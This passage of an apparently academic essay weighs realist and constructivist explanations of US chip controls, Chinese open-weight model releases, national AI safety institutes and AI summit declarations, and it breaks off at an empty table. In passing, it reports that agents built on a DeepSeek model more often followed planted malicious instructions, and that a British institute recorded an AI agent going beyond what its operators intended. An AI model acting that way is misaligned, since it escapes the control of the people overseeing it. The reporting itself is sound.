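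An offensive realist could reply that sales keep China dependent. Lutnick argued in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The economist Albert Hirschman made the general argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945): a country gains influence over its trading partners when they would find it hard to do without the trade. If Chinese engineers write their software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei loses customers, and Washington can threaten to cut off sales.

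American policy on chipmaking equipment supports this reply. The United States kept restricting the machines China would need to make advanced chips even after it allowed sales of the H200. A government that wanted a dependent customer would do the same. The United States would have had less reason to keep these restrictions if it had stopped worrying about Chinese power or begun to see China as a friend.

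Chips create weaker dependence than gas does. A country that loses its gas supply feels the effects within weeks, whereas an H200 in Shanghai keeps working for years after sales stop. China could use imported chips to train better models, and perhaps to design better chips, while it builds its own chip industry. Its efforts to limit purchases also suggest that it understands the danger of dependence. Washington weakened the dependence argument by stopping and then resuming H20 sales within three months, which showed Chinese companies why they needed another supplier.

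The argument also makes realism harder to test. If denying chips and selling them both count as ways to gain power, no chip policy can contradict the theory. To avoid this, realists should say beforehand when making China dependent on American chips ought to matter more than denying it those chips. One plausible rule is that the United States should sell a chip when China can make a similar one and refuse when it cannot. Selling the H20 fit this rule fairly well, because Huawei already had chips that were faster at calculation. The H200 is more doubtful, because Huawei's best chips come fairly close to it but Huawei cannot make nearly enough of them.

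The sale is awkward for constructivists too. In his statement for the Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar called China an enemy and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale" to it, yet the administration had allowed sales of a very powerful chip since January. A constructivist might say that Trump, who speaks warmly of Xi, sees China less as an enemy than Congress does. That would explain why he allowed sales that many in Congress opposed, but so would Nvidia's lobbying or Trump's wish for revenue.

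### Allies and third countries

The diffusion framework gave eighteen countries nearly unrestricted access, including France, Britain and South Korea, which all have fairly strong AI industries. If capability decided whom the United States restricts, the framework would have been hardest on countries with strong AI industries. The United States evidently did not fear these countries' progress as it feared China's, which supports Wendt's view that a friend's strength matters less than an enemy's. Realists will again answer that none of these countries could overtake the United States.

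The US AI Diffusion Framework limited chip purchases by Poland and Portugal, which are NATO members, and by Israel, a close partner, although none of them could threaten American power. US officials wanted chips to go to countries that could protect them and prevent resale, so they partly judged how well a country could control its exports, which is not an important factor in either realism or constructivism.

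The November 2026 rule raises the same difficulty. Thailand is an American treaty ally and Singapore a close military partner, but advanced chips sent to either country now need a licence. Chips for American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, while chips for a British or Japanese company in Bangkok are not. Washington can punish an American company more easily than a foreign one, so the exemption may reflect a preference for owners it can control more than any view of Britain or Japan. Ultimately, though, the rule exists because chips might be diverted to China.

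American identity might also lead Washington to favour democracies. Chatham House quotes the phrase "democratic AI rails" for an international data-centre project between OpenAI and the US government. But the project includes the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved large chip sales to a state-backed company in Saudi Arabia. Both countries have money and cheap energy, and both offered to invest heavily in the United States. This suggests that political values had little influence on these decisions.

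The June order treated friends and enemies alike, but it is weaker evidence against constructivism than it first seems, because ideas about who was hostile helped to justify it. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that a source close to Trump gave Britain "zero chance" of special treatment. Britain has no leading model of its own, so the order was not a response to British capability. Officials feared that hostile governments would use Mythos, and they were willing to inconvenience everyone, including Britain, to prevent it.

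Friendly relations with the United States mattered more in the decisions that followed. After American organisations regained access, Anthropic and the government planned to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes an existing programme to sell allies complete AI systems, with faster licence reviews. The administration wanted friendly countries to use American AI while keeping the ability to cut them off.

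Several of those countries concluded, as realists would expect, that depending on foreign technology is risky. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country in that position "can be unplugged overnight". Britain had already set up a £500 million fund for its own AI developers, and the European Commission had proposed measures to strengthen European chips, AI and cloud computing earlier in June. Both plans predate the order, which suggests that the allies already had doubts about relying on America. However, none has given up American AI. In the same weeks, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of minerals and AI components.

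## Open-weight models

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that beat every rival in a blind test of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. The company published the model's weights eleven days later. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed this, as Cheung and Wang report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute.

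Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and the government encourages them to, even though a government competing for power has a reason to keep its best technology from its rival. Moonshot, for example, made Kimi K3 available to everyone, including American companies. The Chinese Communist Party also controls information tightly, yet officials cannot recall a published model or see what people do with it.

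### What China gains

The realist explanation starts with China's shortage of compute. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent as much as the United States. Epoch AI estimated that China's large clusters had about a fifth as much compute as America's in 2025. Either shortfall would be a serious handicap.

The four biggest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Luong also cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $98 billion for China, so the American companies may have spent about four to nine times as much. The largest American training run in Luong's comparison, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 33 times as much computation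 as the largest Chinese one, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

A company with too few chips has trouble serving its users while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, many of those users will run the model on their own chips, and some will improve it for free. Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Most AI engineers write software for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, which makes it hard to switch to another supplier. When a strong model's weights are public, Huawei's engineers can adapt their chips and software to it directly. Liang thinks Chinese products are quickly eroding Nvidia's advantage in software, although it still takes four Huawei chips to do the work of one from Nvidia.

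Free models also attract users abroad. Cheung and Wang cite research showing that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. Programmers have made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Neither number is a good measure of influence, since one automated system can download the same file many times and a modified version may be a student's experiment. Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen, which is stronger evidence of influence because Singapore has money and good relations with American companies and could have chosen differently.

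Publishing model weights poses little risk to China as long as the United States is ahead. An engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the compute to run the best Chinese models on a scale that could threaten China. The United States has enough compute, but it also has stronger models of its own. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that a country in second place can expect its rival to run into new dangers first. If an American model proved capable of something terrible, Beijing might still have a few months to stop a Chinese one from being published.

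This explanation has a weakness that realists should take more seriously. Waltz asked of any exchange who would gain more, and the United States could run many more copies of Kimi K3 than China can. It could also apply any efficient technique that Chinese developers publish to much larger training runs. For example, DeepSeek's R1 helped to popularise large open models that use only the relevant parts of the model for each request, and Luong notes that this design is now standard in leading models. It is hard to know whether American laboratories learned much from R1, because they rarely publish what they had already worked out. If they did learn a lot, China may have strengthened the United States more than itself.

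### Why the party tolerates it

Webster thinks it unlikely that open models will help dissidents organise and that the party will then forbid them, as foreign observers often predict. Anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to use platforms that check users' identities and monitor what they write, and an AI model does not change that. Developers also train some political caution into the models before release. Running the most capable ones at full strength can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, which few dissidents have.

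Some Chinese scholars go further and argue that open weights make the state more secure. At a meeting held by China's Supreme People's Court in May, Gu Lingyun of Peking University called them "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". A ministry that relies on a foreign closed model sends its data abroad and may lose the service overnight, as Anthropic's foreign users did in June. With a Chinese closed model, the data can stay in China, but the company could still cut the ministry off. A ministry with the weights can run the model offline and train it further on secret documents.

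This gives the state a good reason to want the weights, but not to let companies publish them, because Beijing could order Moonshot to hand over a private copy. To explain publication, we still need its benefits to companies, chipmakers and China's influence abroad, or a belief that China ought to share the weights.

### Openness as a gift

China presented itself as a defender of developing countries long before Kimi K3, and a constructivist can see open models as part of that role. In its "AI+" plan of August 2025, the government promised to help the Global South strengthen its AI. Xi told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that "we must" encourage "open source and openness". At the same conference, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it says will help developing countries catch up.

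Webster notes that Xi's phrase about openness dates from the national AI plan of 2017. That was five years before the first broad American chip controls, so Chinese officials did not invent the phrase to make the shortage those controls caused look like a choice. But in 2017 it referred to sharing software and research in general, and China was behind then too. In his 2026 speech, Xi also paired the phrase with a call to keep AI secure and controllable. Webster takes the speech as evidence that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

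In an article written with Xu Lei and quoted by Cheung and Wang, Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, China, describes open weights as a "digital public good", but expects the countries that use them to "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules" and thinks it works better than exporting rules alone.

Realists and constructivists can both cite this passage. The strategy is meant to increase China's influence, which is what a realist would expect of a gift from a great power. But Zhang expects that influence to come from other countries coming to regard Chinese standards as normal, not from threats or payments, and constructivists have more to say about how that happens. Because he is a professor and not an official, his article is better evidence of how educated people in China justify the policy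 than of why the government adopted it.

He may be too optimistic as well. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that Chinese censors would not allow, and published it as R1 1776. Users can take the technology and remove at least some of the rules. A developing country that builds its public services on Qwen may adopt Chinese technical standards for convenience without changing its position on censorship.

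### The companies have their own reasons

Zhipu kept its main model closed in 2024 but changed its mind after the success of R1. Li Zixuan, who works on product strategy there, said the company realised that publishing a model could make it famous and still bring in paying customers. He said it had to "expand the cake first" before eating any. He also said that American customers would not use a Chinese model through an API, which connects them to the developer's servers. They are more willing to use a model they can run themselves, because their data never goes to a Chinese company.

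Bigger companies have less need to publish their weights. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it has the chips to serve many users itself. It withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max and later those of the strongest version of Qwen 3.6, and Chinese media reported an argument between its engineers, who wanted to publish everything, and managers who wanted the revenue. Alibaba resumed publishing its best weights with Qwen 3.8, but like Moonshot, it now seeks a share of what other companies earn by running them.

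These differences are hard to explain with either theory. ByteDance and Moonshot are both Chinese companies, so neither China's position nor its identity can explain why one publishes its model weights and the other doesn't. Ordinary business reasons explain this much better. Realists and constructivists still have to explain why the government left the choice to the companies, a decision officials began to reconsider in 2026.

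### What Beijing has decided

At the Supreme People's Court meeting in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed dividing open-source AI into three levels. Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic technology, but they would need a security assessment and face export controls for frontier technology. In principle, they could not publish the most sensitive technology. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a list of forbidden releases, including models that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

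By early July, China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. According to Reuters, as summarised in *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026), the talks covered both open and closed models, but the limits might apply only to future models and might never take effect. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights about three weeks later.

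On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology issued a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, whose export they proposed to ban or restrict. They asked for comments by 15 November and do not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Effective immediately and until the final list is in force, companies must register before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad.

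The draft would restrict open models much less than Chen's proposal. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) reported that the draft would restrict models with more than two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. But models that are already public would be exempt, and companies that publish new ones would get licences automatically. The Ministry of Commerce expects getting a licence to be nearly as quick as filing a form, according to Xie and Huang's *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revised Export Catalogue* (2026), a report for Xinhua. Models trained on the state's most sensitive data and AI that writes malicious code are on the forbidden list, so the automatic licences presumably don't cover them.

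Foreign customers could keep using restricted Chinese models through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), whereas the American order on Anthropic's models in June cut off that kind of use. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would normally need a licence, so a Chinese company might find it easier to publish a model to the whole world than to install it for one foreign bank. This makes sense if officials want Chinese models to spread and also want to know who is buying the unpublished ones, but it would be strange if they mainly feared foreigners obtaining Chinese models.

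The first results were permissive. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was available to download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke concluded in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was letting the flow of models continue while making clear that it could stop it.

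By December 2026 China had required companies to register and had drafted a list that could become much stricter if officials stopped granting licences automatically. It had not banned open-weight releases in general or required a security review before release.

### Reading the draft

Several details of the draft fit realism well. Yuyuan Tantian mentions thresholds based on capability, including 10²⁶ training operations and a rank among the world's ten best. The computation threshold is nearly seven times what Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max in 2025, so it would cover few Chinese models of that generation. The Ministry of Commerce also promised to remove technologies from the list once they were no longer advanced, according to CCTV News' transcript of its answers to reporters (2026). These rules would tighten as a technology became more valuable, regardless of the buyer.

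China is far ahead of everyone else in solar power, and in the same draft the ministries proposed banning the export of production technology for some of the most advanced panels. Cheap solar panels would help poor countries at least as much as chatbots would. If China were open mainly because it wanted to help them, we would expect it to share both technologies freely, but it is more generous with the one in which it lags.

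A constructivist can reply that programmers have shared code for decades while solar manufacturers have never published their factory methods, so a norm of openness might apply only to software. China also remains free to sell the panels themselves. The pattern has an exception too, since the draft restricts some AI chip designs even though China is behind in chips. A realist could say that sharing chip designs would win China no users, but this explanation comes after the fact.

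Identity may still affect who gets the best terms. Chinese officials deny that the draft is aimed at any country, and Yuyuan Tantian contrasts it with American rules that treat countries differently. Yet the ministry promised extra help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. An open release can't favour members in this way, because the same file is available in every country. If Beijing begins to replace open releases with private transfers to members, it will be choosing partners much as the United States does.

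### American policy

The United States has tolerated open weights more than offensive realism predicts a leading power would. In 2024 the Commerce Department advised the Biden administration to monitor them but not to restrict them yet. The diffusion framework controlled the weights of the strongest closed models but exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one. Had the framework survived, each stronger open Chinese release could have freed more American models from control, since there is little point in restricting a model when a better one is freely available.

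In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration went from tolerating open models to encouraging them. It left developers to decide whether to release their models openly, but it wanted the country to have leading open models "founded on American values", which is an appeal to identity. It also argued from power, saying that such models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. The plan appeared six months after DeepSeek's R1, so Washington may simply have been copying a rival's success, as Waltz would expect. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August, but they were weaker than its best closed ones.

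As set out earlier, it would count against realism if a leading state kept allowing releases that benefit its rival's army. One episode is weak evidence of this. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta. Washington did not respond by restricting open models. But the researchers had used a small, fairly old version of Llama, so the army probably gained little. A realist would find it much harder to explain why the government let a company publish a model like Mythos 5. That question has not come up, because the companies with the best American models prefer to sell access to them.

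American officials worry more about Chinese models coming in. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes how Kimi K3's release started an argument in Silicon Valley over whether to ban Chinese open models. Cheung and Wang add that by July people in Washington were discussing bans based on a model's country of origin, and labels that would tell users where a model came from. A bill that Moolenaar and others introduced in June 2025 would have stopped federal agencies from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

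Cheung and Wang think Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights. This is roughly true of files that a Chinese company has already published, since American export law does not cover published information. But Washington can pressure the company. It put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry objected to sanctions on Chinese AI firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The Commerce Department can also restrict technology from countries it lists as foreign adversaries, as it did in 2024 when it banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

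A general American ban on Chinese open-weight models would be odd on strictly realist grounds. An American company that uses Kimi K3 gets useful technology for free, and if it runs the model on its own computers, Moonshot learns nothing from that use and can't switch the model off. A state that cared only about relative power might welcome this. It could also reasonably refuse the model because it may contain hidden flaws and would take customers from American developers, but any country's models may have hidden flaws, and a strong French model would take customers too. If Washington tested every foreign model in the same way and banned those that failed, power and security would be enough to explain the policy. If it banned Chinese models that had passed the tests and had no similar rule for French ones, that would suggest it objected to the models because they were Chinese.

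### An observation that would separate the theories

We can infer little about China's motives from its openness as long as openness also serves its interests. The theories' predictions should differ once a Chinese company takes the lead, since realists expect Beijing to stop it from publishing its best model. The test would be clearest if the model would obviously help the American armed forces or American industry. If Beijing did block publication, constructivists who think openness has become part of China's role would still expect it to justify the decision as an exception and offer developing countries something else.

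The October draft makes this easier to observe, because officials would have to withdraw or delay a licence they had promised to grant automatically. But American chip controls may postpone the test, because Beijing can safely let Chinese companies publish for as long as the controls keep them behind. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects to need a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad.

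The test may come sooner for models that control robots than for chatbots. Luong expects China's large manufacturing industry to produce factory and machine data that American companies can't easily match. A Chinese company could therefore have the best model for controlling robots while Chinese language models were still a few months behind. American manufacturers would want to download it, and the Chinese government would have to decide whether to let them.

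## AI safety institutes

About a dozen governments set up similar AI safety institutes between 2023 and 2025. This makes the institutes a better case for studying emulation among states than chip controls or decisions about model weights, which mostly concern a government's rivals. Waltz and Finnemore offer different reasons why governments might have set up similar bodies.

### Two reasons to copy

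Waltz argued that competing states imitate the military innovations of the most capable among them, because those that fall behind may lose a war. In the nineteenth century, for example, Japan's new army began with French advisers but turned to German ones after the German states defeated France in 1871. If safety institutes spread in the same way, the states that found them would be those that build advanced AI or fear a rival that does. These states would wait for signs that another state's institute has been useful, and would give their own institutes access to secret intelligence and the power to make companies hand over their models.

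*International organizations as teachers of norms* (Finnemore 1993) studied the government bodies that plan and coordinate science, which were rare before 1955 and common twenty years later. It tested whether the states that created them had greater need for them, for example because they had more scientists or spent more on research or defence. These measures of need did not match the pattern of adoption. The Congo set up a national research council in 1963, when it reported having only nine scientists in research and development jobs.

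Finnemore found that governments acted because UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, encouraged them to. UNESCO held regional conferences on science policy and sent missions to countries including Algeria, Ethiopia, Iran and Venezuela to help them set up agencies. In Lebanon, a UNESCO official's draft law for a research council was merged with a draft by Lebanese scientists. UNESCO's director-general privately wrote that the project had great value as an example. Finnemore concluded that UNESCO had taught governments to see coordinating science as part of a state's job.

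Some of the first countries to create science agencies had more practical reasons. Britain created its science department during the First World War, after learning how much it depended on German industry for dyes and optical glass. Practical need can therefore explain the first few agencies, even if a norm explains most of the rest.

Finnemore acknowledged that working in UNESCO's own archives might have led her to exaggerate its influence. A poor government might also have wanted the foreign experts who came to advise its new council, and so acted from ordinary interest rather than because of a norm. Still, if her account holds for AI, even states without leading developers should found institutes, often with few powers, soon after an international meeting has promoted the idea.

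### Who founded an institute, and with what

Britain and the United States both announced institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit on AI safety. Others soon followed.

| Government | Founded | Money, staff or origin |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain** | November 2023 | £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff |
| **United States** | November 2023 | $10 million a year |
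| **Japan** | February 2024 | Part of an existing public agency |
| **Singapore** | May 2024 | An existing university research centre took on the role |
| **European Union** | 2024 | The AI Office, with more than 125 staff |
| **Canada** | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| **South Korea** | November 2024 | Part of a state electronics research institute |
| **France** | January 2025 | Coordinates existing agencies |
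| **China** | February 2025 | A coalition of existing laboratories, universities and think tanks |
| **Australia** | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million |

Only the European Union gave its AI safety body strong legal backing. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. The British and American institutes depend on voluntary agreements with companies.

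The timing fits Finnemore better than Waltz, who expected states to copy proven successes. The British institute published its first test results in May 2024. Japan had already founded its institute by then, and Singapore named its own within days, so neither could have been copying a proven success. A realist can reply that both wanted to stay close to the country with the best models and that an institute was a cheap way to do so, though this motive, while based on power, differs from the one Waltz gave for emulation.

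Britain also spends far more on its institute than the United States does. The American institute began with $10 million (EA Crux Project, *US AI Safety Institute*) and still gets only that much each year, about an eighth of the British budget (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). If budgets followed AI strength, the American one would be larger. The comparison is a little unfair, because American intelligence agencies and nuclear laboratories also test AI. But Britain has a practical reason to spend more, because it has no leading developer and its institute lets officials examine foreign models before release. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful AI.

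Kenya is the closest case to the Congo's research council. It became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024 even though it had neither a leading developer nor a dedicated institute. Membership still had a practical use. In 2025 the network tested how well models' safeguards worked in ten languages, including Kiswahili, which American companies have little commercial reason to check carefully. Kenya may have joined to look like a responsible state, to get better information about the AI its people use, or both.

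### From safety to security and standards

In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, according to *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a notice from the defence industry's trade body, ADS. The government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

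That June, after Trump's return to office, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. In autumn 2026, after Trump ordered the whole government to call AI "super intelligence", the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to comply with the order.

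The network dropped "safety" from its name too. Since December 2025 it has been the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The American centre's new duties are better evidence for realism than its new names. In March 2026, NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, listed tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries among the centre's main tasks (NIST, 2026). The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, adds that the centre will look for hidden flaws in adversaries' systems, oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A realist would expect a great power to use a technical agency this way.

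Both governments dropped the word "safety" without embarrassment, so any norm that a proper state should have a *safety* institute was weak. They also dropped the work that contributed least to national security, such as research on bias. If the norm had mattered more than security, London might have defended this work or at least apologised for abandoning it.

But neither government closed its institute. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and he could easily have abolished a $10 million office too. In June 2026 a House committee approved a Republican's bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

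### What the institutes test

The American centre has kept working with some of the same partners through both changes of name. In February 2025, when it was still called a safety institute, it agreed to develop tests with the company Scale AI. The first result was a set of 600 questions on chemistry, a subject the government had chosen, which Scale published in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale had tried the questions on about 30 leading models, and that the best answered roughly 67 percent correctly. Even when models recognised that a question might have a harmful use, they usually answered it.

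The centre already had agreements giving it access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and in 2026 it signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the agreements cover tests before and after release, and that the centre had renegotiated its earlier ones to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions.

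Much of the centre's published work is about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average twelve times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. It also counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government claims. In 2026 it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Warning users about a rival's products is useful to the United States whether or not officials believe that responsible states test AI.

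By August 2026 Congress was asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports on certain AI systems. The centre had no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The centre still publishes advice on methods. In November it asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do things they could not otherwise do, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A realist could see this as a government sharing harmless methods and keeping sensitive results to itself, but the White House may just have wanted to spare American companies bad publicity.

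The British institute has a larger public role. In September 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament about the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) also mentions an incident that the institute had reported in its own work, in which an AI agent went beyond what its operators intended. In October the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre jointly announced new protections against AI risks, set out in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026).

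A dispute that autumn showed how much the British institute depends on American goodwill. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain tested them, "because they're American companies". For the second time in a month, Anthropic declined to submit a model for British testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The British institute had no legal power to require the company to submit one.

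Washington had dropped its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The request is hard for constructivists to explain, because Britain is one of the United States' closest friends and the two institutes had done joint tests. Realists can explain it by arguing that a leading state wants to know about its own technology before anyone else does. The reversal is harder for realists to explain, but only slightly, since the United States loses little when British experts find flaws in American models.

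### China's institute

Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris in February 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which were already studying AI safety. The association mainly lets them speak to foreigners as a group.

China could already control its AI developers without a new body. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to register many public chatbots and pass a security assessment before offering them, which gives Chinese regulators more power over AI models than the British or American institutes have. China seems to have founded the association largely because other countries had institutes and it needed an organization to represent it among them. This is close to what Finnemore found, although a realist can say that China wanted influence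 wherever other states were discussing standards.

In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the Chinese authorities had begun building their own benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false answers.

China does not belong to the international network. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* listed the same ten members that founded the network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The members met in Seoul that month and completed their first guidance on how to test AI. The network's language tests included Mandarin and Cantonese, but no Chinese institute took part.

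The network includes Kenya but not China, which has the best open-weight models. This suggests that better testing isn't its only purpose. Realism and constructivism can both explain China's absence as easily as they explain the chip controls. But India isn't a member either, although it announced an institute in January 2025 and has reasonably good relations with most of the ten members. The network may simply have stopped adding members.

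Contact with China happens elsewhere, through talks between the two governments and through scholars. In November 2026, for example, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how each country could check that the other was keeping its promises on AI safety.

### Did governments just need the staff?

The simplest explanation for the institutes is that governments needed people who understood AI. Without their own testers, they had to rely on companies' word. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argued that in September 2026 safety claims still depended entirely on tests that companies ran themselves or assigned to firms they chose. A government may need better information to defend its computer networks or decide which AI to buy, whatever it thinks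 of its rivals or of the proper role of a state.

Need probably explains the British institute better than either theory of emulation does, because Britain hired many technical staff and ministers use their results. It explains the spread of institutes less completely. A government could have hired a few engineers into its cyber security agency without calling them an institute. Singapore gave the role to a centre it already had, and France mostly coordinated existing agencies. Need can explain why these governments wanted expertise, but not why they presented it in such a similar form within about fifteen months. They may have wanted to look responsible, to join the network, or both.

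Need is also harder to measure for AI than it was for science. Finnemore could reasonably say that a country with nine scientists had little science to coordinate. A country with no AI developers may have millions of people using foreign models, so its government could still need an institute.

Finnemore compared dozens of states over several decades, but only about a dozen governments have AI safety institutes. Their choices were not independent, since most are American allies and many attended the same summits. With so few cases, no statistical test can separate the effects of need, imitation and the wish to please Washington. Researchers can still examine individual decisions, as Finnemore did with Lebanon. They would need to find out who proposed an institute, what problem they wanted it to solve, and whether anyone discussed its function before choosing its name. Most of the records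 that would show this are not yet public.

These cases are evidence against the simple version of Waltz's argument, in which states wait to see what makes others strong and then copy it. They are also weak evidence against the idea that allies merely follow Washington, because Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, five months after the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own.

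## Summit declarations, new organisations and US-China talks

Governments signed many international declarations on AI between 2023 and 2026. Signing one requires almost no money or staff, unlike running a safety institute, and no authority can enforce it. Realists therefore expect these declarations to have little effect, while constructivists think a government's public statements can limit what it does later.

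Mearsheimer's realist argument in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) is that institutions "have minimal influence on state behavior". He thought states sign agreements that suit them and stop complying when the agreements no longer do.

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and is not bound by it, and the listener cannot check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things. Two drivers who meet on a narrow lane can believe each other's hand signals, because neither wants a crash. On this view, Washington and Beijing could believe each other about an AI accident that both want to contain, but they would have much less reason to believe each other's assurances that they were not racing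 to develop advanced AI.

Constructivists reply that others can quote a government's public promises back to it. In *The Community Trap* (2001), Frank Schimmelfennig asked why the European Union agreed to admit poor ex-communist countries even though several members expected to lose subsidies and influence. For decades the members had said that European integration was open to all the continent's democracies. Supporters of enlargement kept reminding them of this, and the reluctant governments could not openly refuse without looking like hypocrites. Schimmelfennig's argument doesn't depend on whether these governments ever believed what they had said.

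The Soviet Union is a harder case, because its government did not have to worry about elections. It signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, mainly to get the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, but the act also committed it to respect human rights. Within a year, dissidents in Moscow had formed a group to monitor that promise. Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that such groups helped to end communist rule. But the Soviet authorities imprisoned the group's founder, and the group had disbanded by 1982. Even if Thomas is right, the promise took more than ten years to have much effect, and the oldest of the AI summit declarations is only three years old.

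Evidence that a promise constrained a government does not necessarily support constructivism. Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who back down from a public commitment may lose support at home. A realist can accept that voters punish leaders for looking weak or incompetent without accepting that states share standards of proper behaviour.

If a government makes excuses for breaking a promise, that is some evidence that the promise constrains it. It is better evidence if the government keeps the promise even when doing so hurts its interests. Rivals' adoption of the same wording is weak evidence if the wording is vague enough to suit governments that disagree.

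### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Text | Who agreed to it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
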